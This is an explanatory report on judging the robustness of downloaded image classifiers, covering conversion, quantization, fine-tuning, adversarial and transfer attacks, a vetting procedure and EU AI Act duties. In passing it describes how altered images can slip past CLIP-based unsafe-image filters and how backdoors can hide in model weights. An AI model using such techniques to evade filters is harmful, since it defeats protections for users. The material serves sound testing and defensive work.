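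Even without an attack, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, with a detector that is right 81% of the time on both real and fake pictures. It catches about 40 fakes and misses about 10, but it also flags about 180 real photographs, so more than four in five flagged pictures are genuine. Publishing a fake can mislead many readers, while rejecting a real photograph can suppress evidence of a crime or damage an honest photographer's reputation. A flag from such a detector is a reason to look for the picture's original source, but it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether the picture is fake.

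### Medical images

People download medical models far less often than filters. Mixpeek's *Image Classification Models* lists 16,000 downloads for Google's cxr-foundation, a model for chest X-rays. In March 2026, Hugging Face showed 417 downloads for a version of RETFound, a model for photographs of the retina. Researchers use both models as starting points for building classifiers, so the robustness of those classifiers also depends on the data and labels each hospital adds.

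A hospital can't use the rates for filters or fake detectors to estimate how a medical classifier will perform on its own patients. Scanners, patients and image quality differ between hospitals. Even if the classifier's error rates stay the same, the share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of brain haemorrhages and correctly clears 90% of scans without one. In an emergency department where 20 of every 1,000 scans show a haemorrhage, it finds 18, misses two and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so 16% of its warnings are correct. In a specialist unit where 200 of every 1,000 scans show one, 69% of its warnings are correct.

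The harm from those errors depends on how doctors use the classifier's output. If a radiologist reads every scan and uses the classifier only to choose which to read first, a false alarm delays another patient by a few minutes, while a patient whose haemorrhage was missed waits in the queue. If radiologists read only the scans the classifier flags, the two missed patients could die. For a slow-growing condition, a missed case may be found at the next check-up, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

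A hospital testing a downloaded classifier also needs enough sick patients in its sample, which is harder than collecting enough scans. If a test of 1,000 scans includes only 20 haemorrhages and the classifier finds 17 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. With 200 haemorrhages and the same 85% detection rate, the range narrows to about 79% to 90%. To learn how well the model works on blurred or noisy scans, the hospital would need a similar number of sick patients among those scans.

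## Does a test result still hold after the model is converted or fine-tuned?

A test result applies to one set of weights, run by particular software on images prepared in a particular way. A company that builds a downloaded classifier into a product often changes all three. Converting a model to another format at full precision should not change its answers, although some conversions have gone badly wrong. Storing the weights less precisely often changes a few per cent of the answers even when accuracy stays the same. Fine-tuning creates a new model, so earlier results are only a rough guide to how it will behave.

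### Different models with the same name

"ResNet-50" is the name of a network design, not a particular file. Anyone can train a network of that design, and the resulting weights depend on the training images and recipe.

Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared 36 designs that appeared under the same name in at least two of four model hubs. They used the hubs' published accuracies and did not rerun the tests. For 12 of the 35 designs with published figures, the highest and lowest accuracies were more than 0.96 points apart, and the largest gap was 2.62 points. ResNet-152, for example, was 76.6% accurate in Keras and 78.3% accurate in Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Torchvision's smaller ResNet-101, at 77.4%, was more accurate than Keras's ResNet-152.

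A single library can also offer very different weights under one name. In the same year, *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, by Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, reported 81.9% accuracy for PyTorch's ResNet-101, 4.5 points above the figure in the hub comparison. PyTorch had probably added a second set of weights, trained with a newer recipe.

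Models with the same name sometimes differ in design too. Montes and colleagues found that one hub offered SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0. Torchvision's AlexNet has 64 filters in its first layer, not the 96 described in the original paper. The mean corruption error divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, so two testers with different AlexNets could give the same classifier different scores. TensorFlow's version of ResNet V2 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224, which gives an attacker 1.8 times as many values to change.

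The hub comparison did not cover robustness, but robustness can vary much more than accuracy. The two large CLIP models that Hesse and colleagues attacked, for example, had almost the same clean accuracy but very different robustness. A user who finds a test of "ResNet-50" therefore needs to check that the tested model had the same weights as their own.

### Conversion between frameworks

A framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, is a software library for building and running neural networks. Developers often train a model in one framework and convert it to another that runs on phones or particular chips. The converted model should do the same calculation with the same weights.

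Louloudakis and colleagues converted four networks (MobileNetV2, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and InceptionV3) from PyTorch and TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a format for small devices. They ran the original and converted versions on 5,500 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the top label differed. In the worst case, the ResNet-101 from PyTorch, it differed on 37%.

This figure measures disagreement, not lost accuracy, because a new label can also correct an error or replace one wrong answer with another. But the original ResNet-101 gets only about 18% of images wrong, so even if all of those received new labels, the conversion must have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least about 19% of images.

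The study also found that a MobileNetV2 converted from PyTorch disagreed with the official TensorFlow Lite version on 57% of pictures. This figure is harder to interpret because the two versions have different weights, so they would disagree on some pictures even after a perfect conversion. But different weights can't explain all of the disagreement. Both originals are about 72% accurate, so both are right on at least 44% of pictures and can disagree on at most 56%. Good networks also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the originals probably disagreed far less than that.

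The team suggests that labels changed because frameworks carry out the same operations in slightly different ways. But small differences in arithmetic seem unlikely to change 37% of labels, since compiler settings that allow faster, less exact arithmetic changed none in the same study. The PyTorch models went through two intermediate formats on the way to TensorFlow Lite, and a mistake in one of those steps is a more likely cause.

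Converting a model can change its predictions. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) reports crashes, as well as conversions that changed up to 100% of labels. Only a serious fault could cause a change that large. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, 2023) describes software that looks for such faults and repairs them. The software fixed 462 of 755 faults, and repaired or improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions.

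Newer converters can do much better. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four public image classifiers with four current tools, including LiteRT, the successor to TensorFlow Lite. In 27 conversions that kept the weights and arithmetic at full precision, no labels changed on 7,854 images. The images came from only 20 ImageNet categories, but the result shows that conversion doesn't have to change a model's answers. One tool's default setting used slightly less precise arithmetic and changed nine of MobileNetV3's labels.

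### Changes in how software prepares images

Rane gave every converted model exactly the same numbers as input. In a real product, new software may also open the image file, resize the picture and convert its colours, and each of these steps can change the pixel values slightly.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on more than 20 networks. ResNet-50 labelled 76.39% of ImageNet pictures correctly with its original software. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost after each change.

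| Change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Different software to decode JPEG files | 0.98 |
| Different resizing method, average | 0.75 |
| Different resizing method, worst case | 1.69 |
| Conversion to another colour format and back | 0.09 |
| Different rounding of image sizes inside the network | 1.24 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | 0.06 |
| All types of change combined | 3.95 |

A company that tests each change separately could underestimate the total loss. Switching to 8-bit numbers caused a loss of only 0.06 points alone but 1.09 points when the team added it to the other changes. Small networks lost the most, and one designed for tiny devices lost up to 9.31 points from resizing alone.

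Adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than ordinary ones under most of the changes. Varying the decoding and resizing software during training worked better. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% across six resizing methods, while one trained with a mixture scored between 75.8% and 76.4%. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can avoid most of the loss with less effort by preparing images exactly as its author did.

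### Storing the model less precisely

A standard model stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization replaces these with whole numbers of fewer bits, often eight, which makes the file smaller and the model faster. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, write the conversion like this:

q = round(r ÷ S) − Z

r′ = S × (q + Z)

Here r is the original value, q is the stored whole number and r′ is the value recovered from q. S sets the size of the steps between values, and Z shifts the range. Suppose Z is zero and a weight is 0.1234. Eight bits allow 256 values, and a step of 0.01 covers the range from −1.28 to 1.27. The computer stores 12 and recovers 0.12. Four bits allow only 16 values, so covering a similar range takes a step of about 0.16, and the same weight becomes 0.16. Many tools also quantize the numbers that pass between the network's layers.

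Rane quantized the four image classifiers to eight bits using each tool's documented settings. The table gives the range of results across the tools that worked.

| Network | Labels changed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4% to 8.1% | 0.15 to 1.86 |
| DeiT, tiny | 3.7% to 9.7% | 0.06 to 0.80 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 10.2% to 73.1% | 2.57 to 55.35 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.0% to 98.1% | 9.33 to 84.25 |

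The two mobile networks lost so much accuracy that any developer who tested them would notice. The changes to ResNet-50 are easier to miss. One tool changed 4.07% of ResNet-50's predicted labels, or about 320 of 7,854, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 points. The tool corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The remaining changes replaced one wrong label with another.

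Most of these changes affected pictures on which the original model was almost undecided. In one example, it gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and quantization reversed the order. Rane used this pattern to design a quick check, in which the developer compares the labels before and after conversion on the 200 training images on which the original model is least decided. The check caught all 40 versions of the image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of labels. It shows whether two versions agree, but not whether either is robust.

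Users can't predict the effect of quantization just from knowing that it is eight-bit. EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.19 points from quantization in *SysNoise* and at least 9.33 in the newer study, though the two studies used different weights, tools and test images. Even with the same tool and weights, the result depends on the sample of images the tool uses to choose its step sizes. Two versions of ResNet-50 made with different samples disagreed on 3.4% of images.

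#### Effects on robustness

These results are for ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues tested quantized versions of four networks on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, on changes in image preparation and under deliberate attack. The quantized models did worse than the full-precision ones on the corruptions and preparation changes but better under attack, and both differences generally grew as the number of bits fell.

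The study mainly covers quantization during training, so the further training may explain part of any change in robustness. A company that only compresses a finished model may see different results. Rounding can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss weaknesses. The team used AutoAttack, which is less prone to this problem, but relying on quantization as a defence would still be unwise, because even a real improvement could leave an ordinary model easy to fool.

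Studies disagree about how much quantizing a model after training harms it. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that storing the weights of DeiT networks in four bits changed their clean accuracy by less than a point but substantially lowered their accuracy on the worst corruptions and on pictures in unfamiliar styles, a loss that a check of clean accuracy alone would miss. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) found that four transformers of the same design lost fairly little accuracy at six and eight bits but about 12% to 17% with "full" 4-bit quantization. The larger loss is probably because that method also quantized the numbers passing between layers.

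*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that vision-language models quantized to eight bits mostly became more robust to artificial noise and slightly less robust to distribution shift. The comparison left out versions whose performance on ordinary pictures fell by 2% or more, so its findings apply only to successful conversions. A corruption score for the original model can therefore be too high or too low for the quantized one, and the only way to find out is to repeat the test.

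### Fine-tuning on new images

People who download an ImageNet classifier often want different categories, so they replace its final layer and train it further on their own pictures. The old robustness score no longer applies directly, because the new model has different labels and weights.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 separately on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They had planned to study six network designs but had enough computing power for only these three. They tested the models with FGSM, PGD and random noise, using perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, and reported the highest and lowest accuracy for each combination.

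Under the two deliberate attacks, ResNet-50 did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in all but one comparison, and MobileNetV2 often did best on MNIST. The study concludes that which model is most robust depends on the dataset. This is plausible, but the results are weak evidence for it because the attacks do not seem to have worked properly.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture the same shade of grey. A classifier would then give every picture the same label and be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories. Yet the lowest accuracy reported under PGD is 23.2% for ResNet-50 and 69.6% for MobileNetV2 on MNIST. Unless the study measured its budgets on some other scale, PGD failed to find a large share of the possible errors.

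The highest accuracies are just as odd. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures but at most 51.2% of those with random noise. The smallest noise budget, 0.001, is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so it should have almost no effect. The team may have prepared the noisy images differently from the clean ones.

Even with perfect attacks, the study could not show whether fine-tuning made the models more or less robust, because it did not compare them with the models before fine-tuning or with the same designs trained from scratch on the new pictures. A useful comparison would also report accuracy at each budget, since the highest and lowest accuracies leave out the results in between.

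#### A comparison with text classifiers

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after fine-tuning in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*. They attacked 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face with six methods that swap words, change letters or rewrite sentences. The average attack success rate was 52.7%, and individual models ranged from about 30% to 78%.

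Ten pairs each consisted of a public model and a fine-tuned version of it. The attack success rate was on average 12.6 points higher for the fine-tuned versions. It rose in all eight pairs based on BERT, a widely used text network, and fell in both pairs based on another network, Electra. Qin and colleagues suggest that Electra benefits from its original training, which teaches it to spot replaced words. This explanation is consistent with attacks that swap words, but two pairs are too few to establish a general advantage.

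Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because all the attacks started from English reviews even though the models were built for very different tasks. The two largest increases were over 30 points, for a Spanish harassment detector fine-tuned from a hate speech model, and over 35 points, for a model that sorts company statements by environmental and social topic, fine-tuned from one that classifies the tone of financial news. It isn't clear what a correct answer to a film review would be for either model. Both may have done badly because the reviews were unfamiliar, not because fine-tuning made them easier to attack.

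The study is a reason to retest image classifiers after fine-tuning, but its percentages don't apply to them. The percentages also include any wrong answers the model would have given without an attack.

### Attacks through a shared public backbone

Many image classifiers share a backbone, the large part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Developers download a public backbone, such as DINOv2, and add a small final layer for their own task. They may keep the finished classifier private, but an attacker can still download the original backbone and use it to prepare altered images.

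Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested how well such images work after fine-tuning. They compared three versions of each model: one with only the final layer trained; one trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones; and one with all the weights retrained. The table shows accuracy on images prepared with the public backbone.

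| Public backbone | Only final layer trained | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

The first version of DINOv2 was 90.5% accurate without an attack, so LoRA gave it little protection, while the fully fine-tuned version seems to have lost very little accuracy, if any. The exact loss is unknown because the study does not report the fine-tuned models' clean accuracy.

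The test was fairly narrow because the team fine-tuned the models on ImageNet and tested them on ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. A company that fine-tunes on a few hundred X-rays might change the weights much less than full training on ImageNet does. If so, even full fine-tuning could leave the model vulnerable. However, the altered images lose some of their effect if software resizes or flips them, as many websites do with uploads.

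The 92.4% is also not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attacker worked with the public model rather than the fine-tuned one. Anyone with the fine-tuned weights could attack them directly and would probably lower accuracy much further. Attacks that transfer better could also lower it. When Pulfer and colleagues prepared images on a different backbone and allowed larger changes, DINOv2 kept 85.5% accuracy against a standard attack but only 39.2% against one designed to transfer.

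A weakness in a popular backbone can affect many products at once. Among the text classifiers on Hugging Face, Qin and colleagues found that ten models accounted for 31% of the fine-tuning they could trace. They also found that 79% of the examples that fooled a public model also fooled its fine-tuned version, compared with 58% for ordinary attack examples (the first figure is 71% in the paper's introduction). For images, CLIP is a likely weak point. An attack on its features cut its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 56% to 0.03%, and four of the unsafe-image filters that Qu and colleagues tested are built on CLIP. If a website ran several filters built on the same version of CLIP, one altered picture might get past all of them.

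## How much should test results change trust in a downloaded model?

A published failure rate should affect a user's trust only as far as the test resembled the planned use. Results on blurred pictures matter for a camera beside a foggy road, and results on images altered to fool the classifier matter for a filter that people want to get past. Neither matters much to a museum that scans its own postcards. Before relying on a classifier, a user should use a few hundred of their own images to test the exact version they plan to run. This can reveal common problems but may miss rare ones.

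### What a result justifies believing

A test on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures estimates a model's error rate, and the estimate may be too high or too low. An attack test can only underestimate the error rate, because it may miss some errors. A robust accuracy of 3% is therefore firm evidence that the model is fragile, while 60% shows only that its accuracy under that kind of attack is no higher than about 60%.

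How much a result should change a user's trust in a model also depends on what they had reason to expect. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers nearly always fail under AutoAttack, so one more failure is little reason to trust a model less. A pass would be surprising, and the most likely explanation is often a weak test. Suppose one in 100 public classifiers is robust, and a weak attack fails to expose ten of the other 99. Eleven models then pass, and only one of them is robust, so a pass raises the chance that a model is robust from 1% to about 9%. Passing a stronger attack that misses only one of the 99 would raise it to 50%. A credible statement that the developer used adversarial training would also raise the chance, because models trained this way are much more likely to be robust.

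The AI Risk Database's 40% failure figure should change trust in a particular model very little, because it describes a group of classifiers tested under unpublished conditions. It justifies testing the model but is not a good estimate of how often that model will fail.

### Margins of error

Even a well-run test uses a limited number of images. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-L had a robust accuracy of 62.3% on 1,000 images. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, with *p* as the measured share and *n* as the number of images, gives:

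margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.623 × 0.377 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.03

On a much larger set of similar images, the same attack would therefore probably leave the model between 59% and 65% accurate, a margin of 3 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. With the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, the margin would be about 1.3 points. It covers only chance in the selection of images, so a weak attack or an unusual camera could cause a much larger error.

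Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because neither model gets an easier set. The comparison depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Swin-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 22 images out of 1,000. If Swin-L alone was right on 70 images and ConvNeXt-L alone on 48, the gap is about twice its standard error (√118, or roughly 11), which is borderline evidence of a real difference. If the counts were 150 and 128, the same gap could easily be luck. A reader with only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart.

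A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about the true failure rate. If a classifier has a true failure rate *p*, its chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

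The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and 300 frames from one video are not. It also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A classifier that gets 300 daytime photographs right could fail on every photograph taken at night. Successes on 300 ordinary images also provide no such bound for images that an attacker has altered to fool the model, because the attacker doesn't pick them at random.

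### Matching the test to the use

The most useful test is the one that reproduces the likeliest cause of costly errors.

| Planned use | Likely cause of errors | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera | Darkness, fog, moving animals | Accuracy under those corruptions |
| Search tool for a museum's drawings | Unfamiliar styles | Accuracy on sketches and art |
| Hospital with a new X-ray machine | A change in how scans look | Accuracy on scans from that machine |
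| Filter for banned pictures | People trying to get past it | Results under simple edits and strong attacks |
| Sorting a company's own product photographs | New products, odd angles | Accuracy on a sample of those photographs |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses the X-ray example to show how new equipment can cause a distribution shift without anyone intending harm. An average over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions would be a poor guide for that hospital, because it includes corruptions such as snow that are irrelevant to X-rays.

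Many users face a mixture of easy and difficult images, and the better model can depend on the proportions. Suppose a tougher model is *a* points less accurate on ordinary images and *b* points more accurate on difficult ones. If all errors are equally bad, the tougher model makes fewer errors overall when the share of difficult images is above:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If an error on a difficult image does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, *b* becomes *k* × *b*. In the earlier ConvNeXt-L example, adversarial training was worthwhile if attackers altered more than about 10% of the images. If each successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

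*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison between an ordinary model and attack-resistant ones. One resistant model was a better choice than the ordinary model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, because the ordinary model beat it when attacks were rare and the first resistant model beat it when they were common. The comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger one would probably have shrunk the resistant models' advantage and raised the 7.1% threshold.

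### Are small-perturbation attacks realistic?

Most attack tests assume that an attacker changes an ordinary picture too slightly for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to keep the change that small, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes. Spammers can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

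An attacker may succeed by submitting ordinary, unaltered images and hoping that the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". If a filter misses 1% of banned pictures, someone who submits 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Adversarial training can make this attack easier, because it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images.

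A model that resists tiny changes to an image may still fail on obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The model was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that could change the background by any amount but had to leave the digit and its edges alone. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed no access to the weights and typically found an error within six tries. MNIST images are much simpler than photographs, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high RobustBench score as protection against stickers, borders and cropping.

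Later evidence suggests that attackers do prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concludes that security staff have given adversarial defences a low priority for this reason. Hyrum Anderson, one of the researchers, also helped create the AI Risk Database. The team found no incidents involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. They then examined web pages from a company's phishing detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, and the attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The team's own slides put the number of low-confidence pages at 9,000, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the selection.

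Criminals have also fooled face recognition without calculating an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others, often to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

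The effort and expense of an attack probably explain much of this. Researchers usually measure effort by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Only three of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed gave any cost in dollars.

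A classifier is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers that combined machine learning with other methods, and the first layers were meant to stop attacks that need many queries. An attacker had to get past every layer, so the robust accuracy of one model would have understated how hard the whole system was to evade.

However, the evidence from incidents is limited. A successful attack that changes a picture only slightly leaves it looking normal, so a victim might record the failure as an ordinary mistake or never notice it. The phishing sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack would have made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page wouldn't have been in the sample. In its 2023 presentation, the team said it could not yet prove that real attackers avoid gradients.

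Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their argument. He pointed out that even when harmful changes are a tiny share of all possible changes, they matter if an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. FGSM generates one altered copy of each image, and that copy is very likely to cause an error in most undefended models. A test that averages over random noise would almost never include it. Goodfellow recommended testing under conditions close to the planned use, since attackers are usually present only some of the time.

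The strongest argument for worst-case tests is that they reveal a weakness that average results hide and that anyone can exploit with downloadable tools. Vassilev and colleagues also argue that testing before release can close off many routes to an attack and make it more work than most attackers are willing to do.

Attack results matter most when the attacker can get the weights. Some studies report black-box success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier research. That finding has little relevance for a company that runs an unmodified public classifier, because anyone can download the same weights.

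For most users, a failure at 4/255 means that a determined person could fool the classifier, not that anyone will. If someone would gain from fooling it, it would be sensible to test simple edits first, because they take less effort for the attacker and adversarial training may not stop them. A user who expects skilled attackers should run both kinds of test.

### A procedure for vetting a model

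A user can check a downloaded classifier in seven steps:

1. Record the identifier of the exact version and keep a copy of its files, because the uploader may later replace them.
2. Finish any fine-tuning, conversion or compression before the main test, and prepare images with the same software the product will use.
3. Label a few hundred images from the planned use. Keep them out of training, and avoid near-duplicates.
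4. Add the kinds of damage that the real images are likely to have, at realistic strengths.
5. If someone could gain from an error, try simple edits and then a strong attack at a stated budget.
6. Run the same tests on at least one other model.
7. Test again after any change to the model, the software, the camera or the kind of image.

Suppose an online shop wants to sort product photographs into 20 departments. Its own studio takes the pictures now, but outside sellers will soon be able to upload theirs. The shop downloads two classifiers, A and B, and fine-tunes both on its own products. It then tests them on 600 other studio photographs, each of a different product. All the results here are invented.

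| Test images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Studio photographs | 552 correct (92%) | 564 correct (94%) |
| Copies with poor lighting, motion blur and heavy compression | 516 correct (86%) | 474 correct (79%) |

On studio photographs, B alone is right on 30 images and A alone on 18. If the models were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the shop has only weak evidence that B is better. Luck is an unlikely explanation for A's 42-image lead on the damaged copies.

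A is two points less accurate than B on good pictures and seven points more accurate on poor ones, so by the break-even formula it is the better choice if more than 2 ÷ 9, or about 22%, of the pictures are poor. If a third are poor, A would be right about 90% of the time and B about 89%, so the shop could reasonably choose based on speed or price. A has a clearer advantage if most of the pictures will come from sellers' phones.

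A model can also have high overall accuracy but do poorly on one department. If only 30 of the 600 photographs show toys and A gets all of them right, its true error rate for toys could still be almost 10%. Adding toy photographs to the test would be more useful than adding photographs from departments that already have hundreds.

Nobody has a reason to fool the classifier while the shop's own studio takes the pictures. Once outsiders can upload pictures, a seller might want to get a hunting knife listed under kitchen tools to avoid an age check. The shop therefore collects 100 photographs of age-restricted products, and model A sorts 90 of them correctly. Cropping the picture, adding a border or pasting text over it makes A mislabel 25 of those 90, an attack success rate of 28%. AutoAttack at 4/255 makes A mislabel all 90.

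The shop could still use A despite these results. Most sorting mistakes do the shop little harm, and a customer who finds a saucepan under garden tools can report it. But the shop shouldn't use the classifier as its only check on restricted products. It could also search the listing's text for words such as "knife", look at the seller's history and have a person review doubtful cases. Even the 28% justifies these checks, because a seller could make those edits with a phone.

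The damaged copies are only a guess at what sellers will upload. After launch, the shop should label a few hundred real uploads and repeat the comparison. If it later compresses A to run on phones, it should test the compressed version too.

### Checks that don't measure accuracy

The procedure doesn't replace a scan for malicious code, which a user should run before loading a model file. A clean scan provides no evidence about how well the model labels pictures, so the user still needs the procedure.

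Both checks can miss a backdoor, which someone who trains or edits a model can add to make it give a chosen answer when a particular pattern appears in the picture. The file contains only ordinary weights, so a code scan finds nothing, and the user's test images almost certainly don't contain the pattern. Vassilev and colleagues warn that people may be unable to inspect a model's weights for flaws as they often can with open-source code. They also cite theoretical work on undetectable backdoors. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* points out that developers who fine-tune someone else's model can inherit such flaws. Choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose reduces this risk.

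### Model cards and standards

A good model card could save users some of this work. To be useful, a robustness result needs to include the exact weights, the test images and how many there were, the corruption or attack, any attack budget, and how the tester calculated the percentage. Hugging Face doesn't require model cards to include any of these details.

The 2025 guide to terms by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives testers a common vocabulary. The guide is voluntary, and it doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that results in research papers on defences routinely can't be compared because the papers rely on different assumptions and methods.

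The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, outlines ways to assess robustness. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter a model's answer. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a failed attack, but Vassilev and colleagues say formal methods are very expensive and need more research before they can handle today's large models. The series helps a tester choose and describe a method, but a user still has to decide what result is good enough.

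### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further by making robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Nolte and colleagues match the article's two main duties to the two kinds of test. Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, so results on corrupted and unfamiliar images are relevant to it. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference, including adversarial examples.

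Most downloaded classifiers will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as robot-assisted surgery, safety components in transport, and software that scores exams or sorts job applications. Sorting product photographs doesn't resemble any of these uses. Nolte and colleagues add that the act doesn't regulate single-task models, such as classifiers, on their own. The duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system that contains one. A student who uploads a skin-lesion classifier would therefore probably have no duty under Article 15, while a company that sells a diagnostic device built on it would.

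Academic studies test models, but Article 15 applies to whole systems and allows a provider to achieve robustness partly through backups and fail-safe plans. A fragile classifier might therefore be acceptable in a device that detects blurred scans and requests new ones, while a strong ImageNet-C score would not make up for the lack of a plan for handling errors.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists separately, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026 through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

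One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that providers who follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official pass mark for blurred images and no official attack budget.

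Researchers have started to fill the gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 to practical checks, such as testing a system on extreme cases, monitoring its incoming data for changes, and deliberately causing faults to see how it responds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that such a general law needs detailed standards that account for each system's context. That seems right for image classifiers, since a blur test designed for a roadside camera would make no sense for a microscope.

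The University of Edinburgh article argues that if "resilient" has its normal meaning, the act has set "an impossibly high bar" for resistance to attack. The test results support part of this objection, since even the best public ImageNet models mislabel more than a third of images under a standard attack. Vassilev and colleagues also note theoretical results suggesting that full robustness may be mathematically impossible without extra assumptions.

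Article 15 can be read less strictly. Although the first sentence of paragraph 5 requires resilience without qualification, later sentences require solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Those measures can include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. Under this reading, a company could comply with a classifier that AutoAttack defeats if the rest of the system catches enough of the errors. Until standards or court rulings settle this, the maker of a medical classifier has to choose its own attack budget and acceptable failure rate, and a regulator may later disagree.
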